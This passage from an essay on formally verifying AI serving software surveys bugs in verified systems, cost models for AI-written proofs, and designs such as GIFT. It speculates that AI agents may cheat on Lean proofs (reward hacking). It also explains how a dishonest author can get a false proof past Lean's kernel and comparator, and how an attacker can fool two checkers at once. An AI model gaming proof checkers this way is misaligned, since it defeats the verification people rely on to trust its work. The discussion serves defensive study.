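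One of the eleven occurred in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified function. The function builds a list of missing entries by calling itself once for each entry. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory available for them and the server crashed. The function computed the right list, but the proof did not cover memory use.

IronFleet's specification did not require a server to execute each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the program's protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they had set out to prove. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the omission was a bug, but users would probably consider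 it one if, for example, a payment went through twice.

The other specification bug was in a test for one of Chapar's client programs. The test checked the wrong variable, so it could never fail. Two of the tool bugs were more serious because they could cause IronFleet's verification tools to approve incorrect programs.

IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no shim bugs. This suggests that engineers can reduce such bugs by extending the proof to cover more components, although one system is weak evidence.

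### A verified program that failed through its runtime

A compiled program also depends on its runtime, the code that supplies it with memory and access to files. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that, for any data shorter than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed. That limit matters for security because an attacker can send any file.

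kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip by a Claude agent in April 2026. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation first, in case the agent gave up on code that it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 automatic testing programs for about 19 hours, and they executed lean-zip more than 105 million times with deliberately malformed input. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

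It did find one in Lean's runtime, which has no proof. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. A 64-bit computer can only count up to 2^64 − 1 and then starts again from 0. If a file gives n as 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves

(24 + 2^64 − 1) mod 2^64 = 23 bytes

and then copies the file's contents into this tiny space and beyond. A ZIP file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger the fault. It was present in every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and other Lean programs that read files could have the same problem.

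The agent also found that lean-zip's archive reader accepted a file's stated size without checking it. A small file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The developers had proved nothing about the archive reader.

A fault in the runtime can also produce a false theorem. Lean has an optional shortcut, native_decide, that runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the answer as proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a function that extracts part of a text. For a part at an extremely distant position, its Lean definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The security company used this mismatch to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company could then "prove" Fermat's Last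 Theorem in a few lines.

Lean's developers fixed the memory error within about three hours of the report and the remaining disagreement within five days. Careful users could have detected the false proof even before the fixes, because Lean can list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind any theorem, and native_decide adds one to the list.

### False proofs that passed the checker

A soundness bug is a fault that makes a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers call their checker the kernel, a term unrelated here to operating-system or GPU kernels. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that seemed to refute the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. Lean's checker accepted it, as did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written in a different language.

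*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a separate bug in each checker. For certain complicated data types, Lean's checker builds a simpler auxiliary type. Some parts of the original type disappeared in this step, and the checker never examined them. Nanoda did examine them, but it failed to check a type name in one kind of expression. Kumar's proof put such an expression in a part that Lean's checker ignored.

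Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example on July 28. Nanoda's bug had a fix a week earlier. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of Lean's design.

A user would hardly ever trigger the Lean bug by accident, because Lean rejects the faulty definition in ordinary source code. A dishonest author could easily get around this by writing a program that runs inside Lean and passes the definition directly to the checker. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this worked even with comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for proofs from untrusted authors. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 kernel type checking bypass via mismatched structure projections*, which records the bug as a security vulnerability, notes that the false proof carries no axioms, so the list of axioms did not expose it either.

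AI tools found other soundness bugs that summer. Patrick Hulin discovered one with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), but it could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more with an AI specialised in security, and they found several. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes for August, lists fixes for at least five soundness bugs, including Kumar's and Hulin's. Two of the five could mislead users of comparator who did not also run a second checker.

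Other proof tools have had soundness bugs too. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) mentions several in Rocq, which was used to prove the xv6 theorem, and some in Isabelle, which was used for seL4. These bugs cast little doubt on seL4, because people wrote its proofs and had no reason to cheat. They are more of a concern for the xv6 theorem, because AI agents wrote its proof, although its Lean translation provides a second check.

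Nobody knows how likely an AI is to try this. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that its author has not yet seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max expects that, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention, because AI companies train models on Lean problems, which tends to produce cheating. Thomas also expects cheating but thinks experts will notice it quickly, partly because they can inspect the file that comparator exports without running any of the attacker's code.

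### How well the usual defences work

Keeping the checker small is the oldest defence, and Paulson argues that Lean has neglected it. Lean's checker has built-in rules for complicated data types, which is where Kumar's bug was. Isabelle instead constructs such types from a few basic axioms, outside the checker. A programming mistake in that construction can make a proof fail but can't turn a false statement into a theorem. However, building the proof tool this way takes developers much more work.

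Paulson is also sceptical about second checkers. He wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case of a second checker catching a soundness error that the first had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs that Selsam's search had found in Lean's checker. This partly answers Paulson's objection, but people had deliberately looked for these bugs, and no real proof had depended on them.

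A second checker protects better against accidents than against attackers. Let A be the set of false proofs that one checker accepts and B the set that the other accepts. Only a proof in

A ∩ B

deceives both. An honest mistake is very unlikely to fall in this overlap if different people wrote the checkers. An attacker, however, can study both programs and needs only one proof in the overlap, as Kumar's file demonstrated. Copied designs enlarge the overlap, and so do outdated versions.

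Lean's developers have since tried to remove programming mistakes from the checker by proving it correct. In October 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and verified under Breitner's supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Con-leche is also fast enough for practical use, checking Mathlib, a mathematics library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

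Lean's official checker verified the proof about con-leche, so a soundness bug in that checker could in principle have caused it to accept an invalid proof. Con-leche also runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, which are unverified. To guard against faults in these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Both checkers would then accept a false proof only if it triggered a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching one in Rust's.

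Users can now run all these checkers with a single command, but de Moura warns that the current method does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Verifying a large part of an AI server could easily produce proofs of that size, since xv6 alone needed 1.6 million lines.

Running more proof checkers does not help if the theorem misstates the intended claim. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction on Lean's whole numbers gives 0 when the result should be negative, so his version counted the primes 3 and 3 as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checks he ran accepted the proof, correctly, because the statement was true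 as written.

The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) raises a similar concern about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. It recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to these papers.

### Where the remaining faults lie

The table classifies the faults found in tests of CompCert, the three distributed systems and lean-zip. It leaves out a handful of CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues do not locate. It counts the stack overflow in Verdi as a fault in surrounding code, following Fonseca and colleagues' classification.

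| Software | Logic covered by the proof | Unverified surrounding code | Specification or model | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 18 | 4 | 4 |

Twenty-six faults in five programs are a small sample. If a share s of the faults that such tests can find were in the proved logic, the chance of finding none there among 26 independent faults would be

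(1 − s)^26.

This drops to 5% when s is about 0.11, so the results are compatible with up to roughly one fault in nine being in the proved part. The true share is probably much lower, because a fault there would normally also require a soundness bug. The programs are unrepresentative too, since most are research software and none runs on a GPU.

If an engineer completed the proof about vLLM's block table, these tests suggest that the verified functions would rarely fail. Faults would be more likely in the specification, in the GPU kernels that use the table, or in the step from Python to compiled code, where a large number might overflow. The engineer should therefore concentrate further testing on these boundaries. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool on this principle, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

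An AI server has far more boundary to test than the three distributed systems, where the code and specifications at the boundary typically came to only a few hundred lines. A verified GPU driver would depend on assumptions about closed firmware that accepts at least 1,588 types of command.

These programs faced lost packets and disk failures, but no attempts by other code in the same process to rewrite their verified functions. The attack that mixed up Alice's and Bob's replies in vLLM rewrote functions from within the same process, so the engineer would also have to isolate the verified functions from the rest of the process.

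## AI-written proofs and the cost of verifying larger software

The verified operating-system kernels each have at most about 12,000 lines of code, and vLLM has about twelve times as many. Whether it is practical to verify a program that long depends on how fast the work grows with the amount of code. The usual estimates are based on proofs that people wrote by hand, and parts of them are out of date because AI agents have since written far longer proofs.

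### A cost model from human-written proofs

The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses the seL4 microkernel as its reference. If a program with L lines of code took P person-years to verify, the predicted effort for a program with n lines is

effort = P × (n/L)².

For seL4, L is 10,000 lines and P is 20 person-years. A program twice as long would take four times as much work. For vLLM, the formula gives

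20 × (146,000/10,000)² ≈ 4,300 person-years.

The table applies the same formula to other software that Shi and colleagues measured, including the small monitor in their own design. The linear columns use proportion, P × n/L, instead of the square. Effort is in person-years.

| Program | Lines of code | Square | Square, 100 times faster | Linear | Linear, 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
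| Monitor | 5,600 | 6 | 0.06 | 11 | 0.1 |
| vLLM | 146,000 | 4,300 | 43 | 290 | 2.9 |
| Cut-down Linux | 1 million | 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| CUDA driver | 1.4 million | 390,000 | 3,900 | 2,800 | 28 |
| PyTorch | 2.4 million | 1.15 million | 11,500 | 4,800 | 48 |

The essay cites a 2008 estimate that the Linux kernel had taken 7,500 person-years to develop, and treats this as the most effort a major, sustained project could muster. Verifying vLLM would fall within that limit even without AI. Verifying the CUDA driver would take 52 times the limit without AI, and would fall within it only with the hundredfold speed-up. Verifying PyTorch would exceed the limit even with that speed-up.

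Speed-ups are less useful than they sound under this model. With an affordable effort E and a speed-up s, the longest program that engineers could verify has

n = L × √(s × E/P)

lines. A hundredfold speed-up therefore allows a program only ten times as long. With E at 7,500 person-years, the limit rises from about 190,000 lines to 1.9 million.

A project within the limit could still take too long. At a tenfold speed-up, verifying a program of 100,000 lines takes 200 person-years, or five years for 40 people even if they never have to wait for each other. At its present rate, vLLM would receive 37,500 commits in that time.

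### How little data the square rests on

The square comes from linking several observations about existing proofs. Effort seems to grow in proportion to the length of the proof, and the length of the proof with the square of the length of the specification. A separate study of seL4's components found that the specification grows roughly in proportion to the code. Together these give

effort ∝ proof length ∝ (specification length)² ∝ (code length)².

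The essay describes its data as limited and its costs as based on a single reference project. The PyTorch figure extrapolates from that project to a program 240 times as long. It covers only the proof, not the work of writing the specification.

P is also uncertain, but it affects the estimates much less than the exponent does. seL4's developers estimated that the work could be reduced to 8 person-years, which would lower every figure in the table by 60%. Assuming linear instead of quadratic growth would divide each figure by n/L, which is about 15 for vLLM, 140 for the CUDA driver and 240 for PyTorch.

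A few more finished projects would not easily settle how fast proof length grows with program length, because proofs differ so much in other ways. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at 8 times the length of the compiler, whereas seL4 needed 23 lines of proof for each line of C. The two projects used different proof tools and proved different kinds of property, so program length may explain little of this difference.

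The effort of verifying an operating-system kernel could plausibly grow with the square of its size, because many of its functions read and change the same tables. An engineer has to show that each function preserves whatever every other function relies on, and doubling the number of functions roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check.

Modular proofs try to avoid this. Engineers divide the program into modules and write a specification for each module's interface. They then verify each module using only the interfaces of the others. With modules of m lines, there are n/m of them, and the model gives

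effort = (n/m) × P × (m/L)² = P × n × m/L².

For a fixed m, this grows linearly with n. The linear columns in the table use modules of 10,000 lines. With modules of 1,000 lines, verifying vLLM would take only 29 person-years and verifying PyTorch 480, without help from AI.

These figures assume that no module bypasses another's interface. That is hard to guarantee in vLLM, where any Python package can replace any function at runtime, and in Linux, where drivers can write to all of the kernel's memory. Engineers would probably have to restructure such programs before a modular proof could work, and the formula also leaves out that effort.

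AI mainly promises to reduce P. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. A failed attempt uses computing time but no human attention. The false Collatz proof of July 2026 showed that checkers can accept a false proof, but producing it took a deliberate search for bugs in two of them.

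### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software with random inputs. Nickolai Zeldovich, who also worked on the xv6 theorem, co-wrote the paper.

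To fuzz a library, a developer writes a short test program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. A fuzzing tool runs the test program with millions of inputs and reports any that make it crash or violate an assertion, which is a condition the developer wrote into the code. For an XML library, the test program might pass the bytes to the parser and then free the memory. The developer doesn't have to describe what the parser should produce.

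Such a test already contains most of what a theorem needs, namely a program to run and a condition for passing. The fuzzing tool checks the condition for one input at a time. The theorem replaces the individual input with a variable x:

for every input x of less than 64 MB, running the program on x ends normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal ending means no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

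To see how a proof can cover them, consider a parser that reserves 100 bytes for a name and copies the name from the file into that space. Suppose it checks the length of the name first, except in files that contain a rare four-byte marker. Purely random bytes match a given marker about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so a simple fuzzing tool could easily miss the mistake. (Better tools keep inputs that reach new parts of the code, and would do so sooner.)

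To complete the proof, Claude would have to show that the length is at most 100 whenever the program reaches the copying instruction. On the normal path, this follows from the check. On the path for marked files, nothing implies it, so Claude can't finish the proof, and the missing fact points to an input that breaks the program. Attempting a proof can therefore also reveal bugs. The developers can then add the check to that path, which allows the proof to be completed.

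According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted the fuzz tests into specifications automatically. This removed the work of writing specifications, which the old model omits, because the libraries' developers had in effect written them years earlier as fuzz tests.

### What Claude's proofs cover

The theorems concern 239 fuzz tests, about two per library, and Rocq checks the proofs. Claude worked on compiled RISC-V programs, each including a small C library called musl, so the compiler is outside the trusted computing base, as with xv6.

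The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, or an average of about 750,000 lines per fuzz test. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

The proofs are far longer than the source code. A parser with 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or roughly 1,600 for each line of source, which is 70 times seL4's ratio. Part of the difference must come from the C library, which becomes part of the compiled program, and from the many small steps that a proof about machine code requires. Nobody has to read the proofs, so their length matters mainly because it adds to the time and computing power needed to write and check them.

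While constructing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that continuous random testing (fuzzing) of the libraries had missed, and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser included in Python's standard library. This is good evidence that such testing leaves many faults behind. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the theorem applies to the corrected version and gives no assurance to users of the old version.

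The theorems establish much less than the functional correctness proofs of seL4. A parser that rejected every file would satisfy them. They also don't cover functions that a fuzz test never calls, or an application that calls the library differently from the test. Some fuzz tests contain stronger assertions, for example that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A theorem based on such a test would cover part of the library's intended behaviour.

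The researchers used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows its published standard. They also had Claude write an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and prove that it follows a formal description of how Python programs behave.

That description could be wrong, because Python's standard interpreter, CPython, has no official formal specification. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases. The comparison is a sensible test of the specification, but vLLM could not run on an interpreter that supports only part of Python, and it also needs many packages written in C and C++.

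The main limitations concern the environment. The proofs do not cover multithreaded programs, unusual hardware behaviour, or dynamic linking, which loads shared libraries when a program starts. The researchers note that most people use these libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm processors and with a larger C library, glibc. The theorems are therefore about compiled programs that hardly anyone runs. A source-code mistake that is absent on RISC-V will usually be absent elsewhere, but another compiler or C library could introduce a new fault.

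Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, raises the related objection that all proofs about compiled programs still rely on a model of the processor and a model of how Linux runs a program. Linux may not behave as the second model assumes, as the kernel flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 show. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". For the libraries, an accurate description would be "cannot crash in these tests, on this processor model, with inputs below 64 MB".

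### Proofs for Intel, AMD and Arm processors

Extending this work to the processors in most AI servers is harder. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project that began in mid-September 2026 and published its first proof on October 30. The proof covers a complete run of a small program on a 64-bit x86 processor, including everything glibc does before the program's own code begins. Zellic, the security company where Leip works, carried out the project with V12, using AI models to help.

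Leip gives a measure of the extra difficulty. Before it reaches the program's main function, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl on RISC-V. For example, one function it calls compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The glibc version used on the researchers' processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it to compare many characters at once.

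This theorem also applies only to single-threaded programs without dynamic linking, running on one specific processor type under an operating-system kernel that never refuses a request for memory. It allows the program to crash during start-up but limits what the program can print before then. The result shows that the method works on x86, but Leip's team had not yet applied it to anything like the 123 libraries.

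*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal encrypted messaging protocol, as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. These properties cover much more than the absence of crashes. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft.

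In this system, a person guides one agent in writing the specification and then approves it. Other agents search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it matches the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The researchers did not change libsignal's code to make the work easier. This matters for AI servers because almost all of their software has also already been written.

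Readers of the theorem still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, nearly four times the length of xv6's source code, although later projects can reuse the processor model. Security properties take more work to specify than the absence of crashes. Cryptographers had also spent years working out exactly what the Signal protocol should guarantee, an advantage that serving engines lack.

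### One person, five AI agents and a chip

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a much smaller group working across many more layers. Over five weeks in July and August 2026, Hickey used ordinary consumer subscriptions to direct five Claude agents, which produced an application, a program for switching between tasks, a compiler and the design of a small RISC-V processor. Each agent had its own job, such as mathematics, the compiler or the chip, and a second agent had to confirm every finished piece of work.

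The agents built this stack in the last seven days of the five weeks. They spent most of the earlier period on theorems about prime numbers, while Hickey developed his working method. The compiler and its proofs have about 5,000 lines of Lean, and the task-switching program and application together have 11,000. PyTorch is far larger, but the agents completed several layers that fit together, which previously took expert teams years.

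For each component, the agents gave Hickey a program, a specification, a proof that Lean had checked, a set of tests and a simplified version of the specification. He never read any of the proofs. Lean also checked that the full specification implies the simplified one, so everything in the simplified version has been proved, though it may leave out some of what the agents proved.

The guarantee becomes weaker as the design gets closer to a physical chip. Lean checks the step from the specification to some of the circuit designs. Other tools then use a SAT solver, a program that searches for an input on which two circuits differ, to check later versions of these designs against the earlier ones. These versions include the list of components from which a factory would make the chip. Lean cannot check this step because no public tool can translate arbitrary circuit descriptions from the standard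 language Verilog into Lean.

Much of the chip never had a proof-checked design. The version that Hickey submitted on August 10 had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288 (31.9%) came from designs that Lean had checked, and the agents wrote the circuits with the other 614 directly in Verilog. The checked designs were for units that multiply numbers and add up the results, and for circuits that send data out bit by bit. A GPU running a language model also mostly multiplies and adds, so these units are a relevant precedent, though on a very small scale.

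Hickey later submitted a revised design with 1,468 flip-flops. The named groups that came from checked designs still contain 288 of them, or about 20%, and the RISC-V core is in the remainder. Hickey doesn't give a percentage for this version because he has not yet repeated the detailed check he used to establish the first version's figure. No physical chip exists yet, and the supplier expects to deliver it in May 2027.

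#### What the work cost

Hickey measured AI use over nearly five days at the end of the project. The agents generated 28 million tokens and added 56,951 lines of Lean, or about 490 tokens per line, although Hickey gives 376. The tokens also include design work and ordinary prose, so neither figure is the number of tokens needed to write a line of proof.

He was active for about 37 of the 117 hours in this period, or nearly eight hours a day. The agents greatly increased what one person could produce, but he still worked full-time hours every day. He is also far from a typical user, since he helped build a proof system as a professor at Caltech.

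Hickey calculated how much longer it took to build something with a proof than without one, and shared the ratio within the project. He withdrew it the same day, when another run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. In one of the three runs, building with a proof took between 10 and 100 times as long, which his original claim had ruled out. Anyone who fits a model of verification time to a single AI project should expect errors of this size.

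The project's error records list about 250 numbered mistakes that the agents and Lean caught during the mathematical part, including claims that were too broad, outdated citations and badly stated theorems. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. Checking proofs had become reliable and took little effort, and most of his attention went to deciding what the agents should prove.

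### Which terms of the cost model have changed

P has fallen sharply for small programs. For xv6, which has 6,657 lines, the old model predicts

20 × (6,657/10,000)² ≈ 8.9 person-years.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents took 102 days. Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else throughout, the human effort would have been about 0.56 person-years, one-sixteenth of the prediction. Their theorem was also harder to prove than the original seL4 theorem. The most plausible speed-up over the next few years, according to the essay, was 3 to 10 times, but that range now looks too low for work of this kind.

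The exponent relating verification effort to program length is still unknown. The 180 million lines from Anthropic and Theorem are separate proofs about fairly small programs, so the total effort is the sum of the effort for each proof, whatever the exponent. To measure the exponent, researchers would need proofs of the same kind of property for connected programs of very different lengths.

The answer makes an enormous difference for the CUDA driver. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of source code. If proofs grow linearly, a similar proof for the driver's 1.4 million lines would have

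1.6 million × (1.4 million/6,657) ≈ 340 million lines,

which is less than twice what Claude wrote for the libraries. If they grow with the square, it would have

1.6 million × (1.4 million/6,657)² ≈ 71 billion lines.

A proof of the first size is conceivable with current AI, although Lean's developers already have difficulty running several checkers on projects of more than 50 million lines. A proof of the second size would be about 400 times as large as the Anthropic and Theorem project. Verifying a program ten times as long as xv6 would help show which estimate is right, since the proof should have about 16 million lines under the first and 160 million under the second.

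The old model also needs a term for the specification. Let S be the human effort of writing and checking it, and s the speed-up of the proof. The total is then

effort = S + P × (n/L)²/s.

Suppose S is 100 person-years for vLLM. A hundredfold speed-up reduces the proof from 4,300 person-years to 43, but the total is still 143. A further tenfold speed-up would reduce the total only to about 104. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that proofs that take less work have moved the bottleneck to specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Hickey's records and the 26,000 trusted lines for Signal support their argument.

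#### Functional correctness

AI agents have now proved functional correctness for programs with a clear standard or a simple purpose, such as zlib and xv6. A serving engine such as vLLM has neither. Its specification would have to define when requests may share memory, how much rounding error is acceptable, and what should happen when a GPU fails. Fuzz tests don't contain this information, so the shortcut that Anthropic and Theorem used would prove only that the engine doesn't crash, and wouldn't rule out sending one user's reply to another.

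The method also works poorly for Python programs. A proof about compiled code would start from the Python interpreter, because vLLM's Python code is data that the interpreter reads. The engineer would need either a proof about the interpreter running that exact code, or a verified interpreter and a separate proof about the Python program. Claude's interpreter is a first step towards the second option.

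#### Concurrency

xv6 is the only one of these AI-written proofs that covers a whole program with several threads. The proofs about libraries and Leip's proof exclude them, whereas a serving engine uses many threads on the processor and thousands on each GPU.

AI can already find errors in concurrent programs without a full proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software kit for building agents. He got 16 sets of fixes, some for race conditions. But Claude wrote a formal description separate from the code, so a proof about that description would apply to the program only if somebody also proved that the two match.

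#### Drivers

There is even less evidence on drivers. Runtime Verification chose one function in a Linux driver for USB cameras. The function reads a camera's description of its video formats. It had two memory errors 16 years apart, and attackers had used the second to unlock phones. The company used language models at every stage of its attempt to rewrite the function in Rust, compare the new version with the original and verify that this type of error cannot occur.

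This function is a realistic target because hostile devices can send it malformed data. It is also among the easiest parts of a driver to isolate, since it only reads bytes and fills in a table. The company replaced the surrounding Linux code with simple substitutes. This leaves out most of what makes a GPU driver difficult, including direct memory access, interrupts and firmware whose behaviour NVIDIA does not document.

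#### Code that changes every day

AI agents usually repaired the xv6 proof within about half an hour of a change, and vLLM receives a commit about every 70 minutes. If repair time does not depend on program length, the agents could keep up with vLLM. If repair time grows in proportion to program length, each repair would take about 11 hours, and nine more commits would arrive in that time.

Several teams of agents could work on different repairs at once, but only if the changes rarely affect the same parts of the proof. Developers could also verify only the versions they release, but every urgent fix would then remain unproved until the agents finished its proof. Until then, a server's operator would have to choose between a proved version with a known vulnerability and a corrected version without a proof.

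## Designs that remove layers from the trusted base

A layer does not need a proof if its failure can no longer break the promised property. Running sandboxes on machines without GPUs, for example, takes the GPU driver out of the trusted computing base for containment. Secrecy and integrity are harder to protect this way, because questions, answers and weights pass through nearly every layer of the server. Researchers have still removed some layers from the trusted base by encrypting the data, attaching a proof to each answer, or rerunning part of the work and comparing the results.

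### Keeping conversations encrypted in the serving engine

GIFT, a design by Shi and colleagues, keeps users' data apart. It works because a serving engine can batch requests and place their data in GPU memory without reading the text. Only the monitor holds the keys and controls the GPUs.

Before the first request arrives, the monitor loads the weights into GPU memory and marks that memory as belonging to the model. It also registers the GPU kernels that the model needs and later launches no others.

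Suppose Alice now sends a question. Her device splits it into tokens and encrypts each one with a key that only she and the monitor have. The device adds 64 random bits to each 64-bit token before encrypting it, so a repeated word looks different each time. The serving engine puts Alice's encrypted tokens in a batch with Bob's. It then asks the monitor to launch a GPU kernel and states who owns each part of the batch.

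The monitor decrypts each part with the stated owner's key. If an attacker has taken over the engine and labels Alice's tokens as Bob's, the decryption fails and Bob learns nothing. If the decryption succeeds, the monitor copies the tokens to the GPU and records the owner of each region of memory they occupy. When the GPU has produced Alice's next token, the monitor encrypts it with her key and returns it to the engine, which adds it to her conversation and requests another. The engine stops when it receives a special encrypted value that marks the end of the answer.

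#### How the monitor tracks ownership

Every byte of private data in GPU memory must have exactly one owner. Each registered GPU kernel therefore comes with a rule for working out who owns its results. For example, one step in a language model adds two matrices, a and b, in which each row belongs to one user. For row i, the rule is

owner(aᵢ) = owner(bᵢ) = u ⇒ owner(resultᵢ) = u.

The monitor refuses to launch the GPU kernel if the two owners differ. When a GPU kernel multiplies a user's row by the model's weights, the user owns the result.

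These rules stop the attack that put Alice's name in Bob's reply. The altered engine requests a calculation that combines Bob's data with Alice's blocks of the KV cache. The monitor has its own copy of the block table, so it detects that the data and the blocks have different owners and rejects the request.

The monitor also controls the order in which GPU kernels that use the same memory run. Otherwise, one kernel could read Alice's KV cache while another was overwriting it with Bob's data. The result would be labeled as Alice's but contain Bob's data.

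The conventional method tracks every number separately, which would be far too slow. For a simple GPU kernel that processes B rows of H numbers, it takes 7 × B × H operations. GIFT needs only one ownership record per row, which reduces this to 2 × B + 1. With 64 rows of 5,120 numbers, that is 129 operations instead of 2.3 million. The monitor does this work on the CPU while the GPU is still running earlier kernels, which hides most of the delay.

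The rules are a weak point because people write them by hand. Shi and colleagues have prepared rules for 29 families of GPU kernel. To check a rule, engineers translate the GPU kernel into C++ and run KLEE, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, to confirm that data flows only where the rule allows. A mistake in the translation could hide a leak. If a GPU kernel's source is closed, engineers have to infer an approximate rule from its observed behaviour, and that rule may miss some flows. This is a serious limitation for servers that use NVIDIA's closed libraries.

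#### Cost and remaining trusted base

On a server with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced maximum throughput by up to 4.1% with vLLM and up to 2.3% with DistServe, another serving engine. A second version, GIFT-CC, also protects conversations from the company that runs the server. On one H100, it reduced throughput by up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a method that needs less compute predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them.

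Most of the 10.7% overhead came from the encrypted traffic in NVIDIA's confidential mode. On a server already using this mode, GIFT-CC added at most 2.4%. Shi and colleagues had only one H100, so they could not measure the overhead for models that need several GPUs in confidential mode.

Some services could lose more throughput than these tests suggest. GIFT's single-owner rule appears to prevent different users from sharing the KV cache when their prompts begin with the same text, and Shi and colleagues do not list such sharing among the features they enabled in their tests.

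GIFT removes the serving engine, its Python packages and most of the framework from the trusted computing base for the secrecy of users' data. The gateway is also outside the base because Alice's device encrypts her text before sending it. The base still contains the monitor and its rules, the registered GPU kernels, the CUDA runtime, the driver, the GPU, the host's operating system and the hypervisor. Alice must also trust the software on her own device.

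GIFT-CC replaces the host's operating system and hypervisor in the trusted base with hardware enclaves and a cut-down Linux. This also removes orchestration software from the base, because its control over the host no longer gives it access to the conversations.

Neither version covers leaks through side channels, such as the timing of an answer, or guarantees that the weights stay secret. Because the rules assign every product of a user's data and the weights to that user, an attacker with an account and control of the engine might be able to order calculations whose results reveal the weights.

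### A cryptographic proof for each answer

With GIFT, users have to notice wrong answers themselves. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets users check answers. Anthropic developed it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes one exact set of weights without revealing them. For each request, it then proves the statement

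there are weights W such that commit(W) = c and model(W, question) = answer,

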